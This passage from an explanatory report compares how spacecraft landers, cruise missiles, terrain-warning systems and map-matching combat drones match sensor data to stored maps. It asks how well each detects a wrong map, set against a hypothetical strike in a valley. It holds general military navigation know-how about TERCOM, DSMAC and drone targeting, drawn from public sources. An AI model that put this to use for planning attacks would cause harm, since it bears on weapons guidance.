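Burns and Lauretta put the chance of an abort at Nightingale at less than 8 percent. With a 0.5 percent chance of unsafe contact, that left at least a 91.5 percent chance of a safe touch. An abort was about ten times less likely at the backup site, Osprey, but Nightingale had more fine material for the sampling head to collect. The mission's planning board was split, but the majority accepted a higher risk of an abort for a better chance of a useful sample, and the mission leaders agreed.

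*Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, notes that an abort was also risky because the thrusters might disturb the site and force the team to use Osprey instead. A completed sampling attempt would probably also disturb the features that NFT used to navigate. In the valley, an attack could similarly destroy the landmarks that the next aircraft needs to match.

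There was no time to consult a person on Earth. The spacecraft was nearly twice as far from Earth as the Sun is, so a radio signal took about 16 minutes to arrive. At 10 centimetres per second, the spacecraft descended the last 5 metres in 50 seconds.

### What the descent showed

The team held two rehearsals in 2020. In the first, in April, NFT matched features from its catalogue, corrected the spacecraft's path, and predicted a contact point 2.6 metres from the target. The second, in August, took the spacecraft lower and also went as expected. In both, the spacecraft moved away from Bennu as planned before reaching a height of 5 metres, so neither rehearsal included the final decision at that height.

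On 20 October, the computer estimated a 0 percent chance of unsafe contact, according to Getzandanner and colleagues, and the hazard map never triggered an abort. The spacecraft touched the surface within 1 metre of its target. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that it collected a sample on the first attempt. Norman and colleagues found that the onboard prediction was off by 3.5 centimetres for the contact point and 1.4 seconds for the time of contact. At the planned speed, 1.4 seconds corresponds to 14 centimetres of height.

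This is very good evidence that NFT could find the spacecraft's position and predict its contact point, but much weaker evidence about the alarm. By the earlier formula for alarm-free tests, one descent without a false alarm gives an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 95 percent on the false-alarm rate. The descent also can't show how reliably the software would have detected an unsafe contact point, because the software never predicted one.

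The check was also meant only to determine whether the spacecraft was about to touch a place that the map marked as hazardous, not to find errors in the whole picture. If a new boulder had appeared after the last survey, the hazard map would still have marked its location as safe. The boulder might have spoiled a match with a nearby feature, but the computer could have continued if the other features matched. The team already knew that Bennu's surface wasn't completely static, because cameras had recorded particles leaving the asteroid and some falling back.

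Matching images also couldn't show how easily the surface would give way, just as they couldn't show the load limit of the bridge in the valley. The sampling head sank almost half a metre into the ground, and the contact threw up a large cloud of particles.

The final descent had no independent sensor check either. The onboard processor couldn't run NFT and the navigation lidar together, so NFT had to infer distance from images. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions of this kind use both. A direct distance measurement could catch some image-matching errors and reduce the need for extremely detailed surface models. It wouldn't catch a hazard missing from the map unless the lidar also surveyed the site on the way down.

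### Mars 2020

NASA's Perseverance rover used a related method when it landed in Mars's Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. According to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*, much of the landing area contained cliffs, rocks or dunes from which the rover couldn't have escaped. Engineers had identified these hazards in orbital images before launch.

During the descent, the Lander Vision System, built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), located the vehicle by matching landmarks in camera images to a map made from orbital images. A second program, Safe Target Selection, used that position and a stored hazard map to choose where to land. According to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars*, if the expected landing point was too dangerous, the vehicle would steer to the safest point it could reach.

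NASA required the rover to land within 60 metres of the selected target. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* divides this allowance among errors in choosing the target, knowing the vehicle's position, and steering to the target. Map matching mainly reduces the position error, so even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee a landing on the target. The rover landed about 5 metres from the target the software had selected.

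The most important difference from Bennu is that the vehicle couldn't back away and try again, so it was going to reach the surface whether or not the images matched. According to JPL slides (2021), the connection to the existing landing system "does no harm" and the vehicle could still land without map matching. Without matching, it would have lacked the information it needed to avoid the mapped hazards.

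A simple example shows why an abort rule from Bennu wouldn't work here. Suppose that hazards cover 15 percent of the area where the vehicle might land. If it ignores the match, it has a 15 percent chance of landing on a hazard. Suppose instead that it uses a match that has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the match is right, the vehicle avoids the hazards, and if it is wrong, the vehicle lands at an effectively random point. Its overall chance of landing on a hazard is then

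0.20 × 15 = 3 percent

In this example, even a fairly doubtful match would be worth using. That would change if a wrong match made the vehicle spend too much fuel or steered it toward an especially dangerous area, so a real lander still needs limits on which matches it accepts. Whether to use a doubtful match also depends on what the vehicle can do without it.

According to NASA, engineers flew the system on a helicopter over Mars-like terrain before the flight, tested the flight hardware, and simulated thousands of landings under different conditions. These tests could include failures that a single successful landing couldn't show. The landing itself is strong evidence that the system navigated accurately in one place and under one set of conditions.

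As at Bennu, two maps had to line up, so engineers aligned the hazard map with the camera system's map. Checking this alignment before launch was as important as checking the match during the descent.

### Terrain and scene matching in cruise missiles

Military use of map matching is much older. American engineers began developing terrain contour matching, or TERCOM, in the late 1950s. The United States later used it in the Tomahawk and in an air-launched cruise missile, both of which entered service in the early 1980s. TERCOM compares measured ground heights with a stored elevation map to correct errors that build up in the missile's inertial navigation system, which estimates position from acceleration and rotation.

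Tomahawk missiles also used the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which compared camera images with stored images to provide a more precise position correction. Both systems used the stored scene as a reference for locating the missile and were not designed to check whether the target was still there.

A missile can also match the wrong place, because two valleys may have similar profiles. According to public descriptions of TERCOM, a missile can compare several successive position fixes and accept a correction only when they agree. This can reject an isolated bad fix, but, as with repeated camera frames in the valley, it helps less if every fix has the same map or altitude error.

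Planners using DSMAC did much of the work of avoiding bad matches before launch. They had to consider whether the stored scene would still match the ground in the expected light and season. Choosing scenes with durable features made bad matches less likely, but it also meant that the system worked best in places selected because they were easy to match.

Flat terrain made TERCOM harder to use. According to histories of the 1991 Gulf War, planners sent some Tomahawks over the mountains of Iran because the Iraqi desert had too few distinctive features.

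Much less is public about what happens when the software rejects every match. A missile might continue with its inertial position and a larger uncertainty rather than cancel the attack. There seems to be no public record of a TERCOM or DSMAC mismatch stopping a mission because the wider picture of the battlefield might be wrong. Reports of missiles hitting their targets don't settle whether this has happened, since they contain little about how the software treated doubtful matches on other flights.

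### Aircraft that check their terrain databases

Military aircraft use the same kind of elevation data to help pilots avoid hitting the ground. TERPROM (terrain profile matching), which originated at British Aerospace and now belongs to Collins Aerospace, estimates the aircraft's position by comparing radar-altimeter measurements with a terrain database. It can then search the database for terrain and obstacles ahead and warn the pilot of a possible collision.

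If an aircraft is 200 metres from its estimated position, TERPROM may correct the error by matching the terrain, which would make its collision warnings more accurate. Knowing the aircraft's exact position doesn't help if a mast is missing from the obstacle database. The Irish Coast Guard helicopter that struck Black Rock carried a different warning system, but Black Rock was similarly missing from its database.

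From the late 1990s, researchers at Ohio University and NASA's Langley Research Center worked on a way to check the terrain database itself, so that pilots flying in cloud could trust a computer-drawn view of the ground. Their method took the aircraft's position and altitude from satellite navigation, then used a radar altimeter to check the stored ground heights along the flight path.

Satellites supplied the aircraft's position, so the software could treat a persistent terrain mismatch as evidence of a database or sensor error instead of adjusting the position to make the terrain fit. It could then warn the crew not to rely on the display. The researchers tested the method on flights in mountainous parts of the United States. This is the clearest example here of a check for an incorrect map.

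Suppose such a monitor uses the chi-square test from earlier to compare 50 independent heights, each with a combined standard deviation of 10 metres. If the database is correct, T averages 50, and a threshold of about 87 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If every stored height is 10 metres too low, T averages 100, and the test detects the error about 77 percent of the time.

A single missing hill is harder to find. If only one of the 50 stored heights is wrong by 40 metres, T averages 66 and the chance of an alarm is about 6 percent. A test for isolated large errors would be more likely to detect it, but also more sensitive to a faulty altimeter reading.

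A monitor that looks straight down also cannot detect a hill missing from the terrain database until the aircraft is over it, which may be too late if the aircraft is flying below the summit. Researchers have therefore studied checks that use forward-looking radar. The downward test could still reveal a misplaced or badly calibrated database early in a flight, before the pilot had to rely on it near a mountain.

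The monitor also depends on reliable satellite positioning. If jamming or false signals move the estimated position to another valley, the monitor may report an error in a correct map. Terrain matching could recover the position, but the software would then be using the database to find the position from which it checks the database. It would need other evidence, such as inertial navigation from before the jamming started, to distinguish a position error from a map error.

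### Map-matching drones

The jamming of satellite signals in Ukraine has increased interest in drones that can navigate by camera. In 2025, the satellite-imagery company Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor, introduced Raptor, software that compares a drone's camera view with stored 3D terrain. The company claims that Raptor can determine a drone's position to within 10 metres without satellite navigation, but accuracy measured on suitable flights wouldn't show how often the software accepts a wrong match over damaged or unfamiliar ground.

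Ukraine's military intelligence agency made a similar claim in 2025 about a Russian attack drone, the V2U, saying it could navigate by comparing camera images with terrain images loaded before the flight. An opposing military's account can be useful evidence about captured equipment, but it isn't an independent test of how well the equipment works. A drone that carries map-matching hardware may also use other methods for much of its flight.

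Even the very precise rendered-view method of Zhang and colleagues (2026) finds only the drone's position and doesn't test whether the map is right.

There seems to be no public evidence that a mismatch with stored imagery has stopped a combat drone's mission. Developers may have built drones that stop in this case without publishing the fact, or they may have designed them to continue on inertial navigation, search for another match, or request help from an operator. A demonstration flight that reaches its destination doesn't show which of these designs the drone uses. To test whether the check makes the drone safer, a developer would have to fly it where its map is wrong and report how often it detected the error and what it did next.

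### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the system compares | Response to a mismatch | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS-REx | Rendered and observed surface features, then the predicted contact point and a hazard map | Correct the position, or back away from a likely hazard | An accurate descent in which the hazard check raised no alarm |
| Mars 2020 | Landmarks in descent images and an orbital map | Correct the position and steer to a safer point, or land without the match | An accurate landing after field tests and simulations |
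| TERCOM and DSMAC | Terrain heights or images and stored references | Correct the position or reject a doubtful fix | Long use for navigation, but little about missions stopped by a mismatch |
| TERPROM | Terrain heights and a stored database | Correct the position and warn of mapped terrain or obstacles | Use on military aircraft |
| Terrain-database monitor | Ground heights from satellite navigation and radar, and a stored database | Warn the crew that the data may be wrong | Flight tests in mountainous areas |
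| Map-matching drones | Camera images and stored terrain or imagery | Usually a position correction; other responses are unclear | Research results and claims by makers and combatants |

OSIRIS-REx and Mars 2020 come closest to linking a scene match with a safety decision, but both used the match mainly to locate the vehicle and then relied on a hazard map that people had made beforehand. The terrain-database monitor tested the map more directly, although it checked only height. In the Astrobee trials, FastCD looked for changed objects, and the method in the 2025 runway-landing study could reject inconsistent image measurements, but neither method's output controlled a mission.

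The successful space missions also had advantages that an army is unlikely to have. The OSIRIS-REx team processed almost 38,000 images for navigation, and its navigation staff grew to the equivalent of more than 35 full-time workers. The team could survey the same small site repeatedly, choose when to descend, and postpone the attempt if something looked wrong. For Mars 2020, engineers had years to prepare a map, and most of the terrain hardly changed between the survey and the landing.

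In the valley, the ridges and riverbed may be almost as reliable as the terrain on Mars. The bridge, the road surface and the trucks are much less reliable. A satellite image may be a week old, smoke may hide the landmarks, and an opponent may move vehicles or put up decoys to exploit what planners expect to see. A reconnaissance flight can collect newer information, but shelling may make it outdated before the next aircraft arrives.

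These differences are a reason to treat position and mission-relevant objects separately. The aircraft could match the ridges and riverbed to find its position, then compare the bridge and field with what planners expected. Satellite navigation or another independent sensor could help test the position estimate, but a person or a separate source would still have to confirm many of the facts about the objects.
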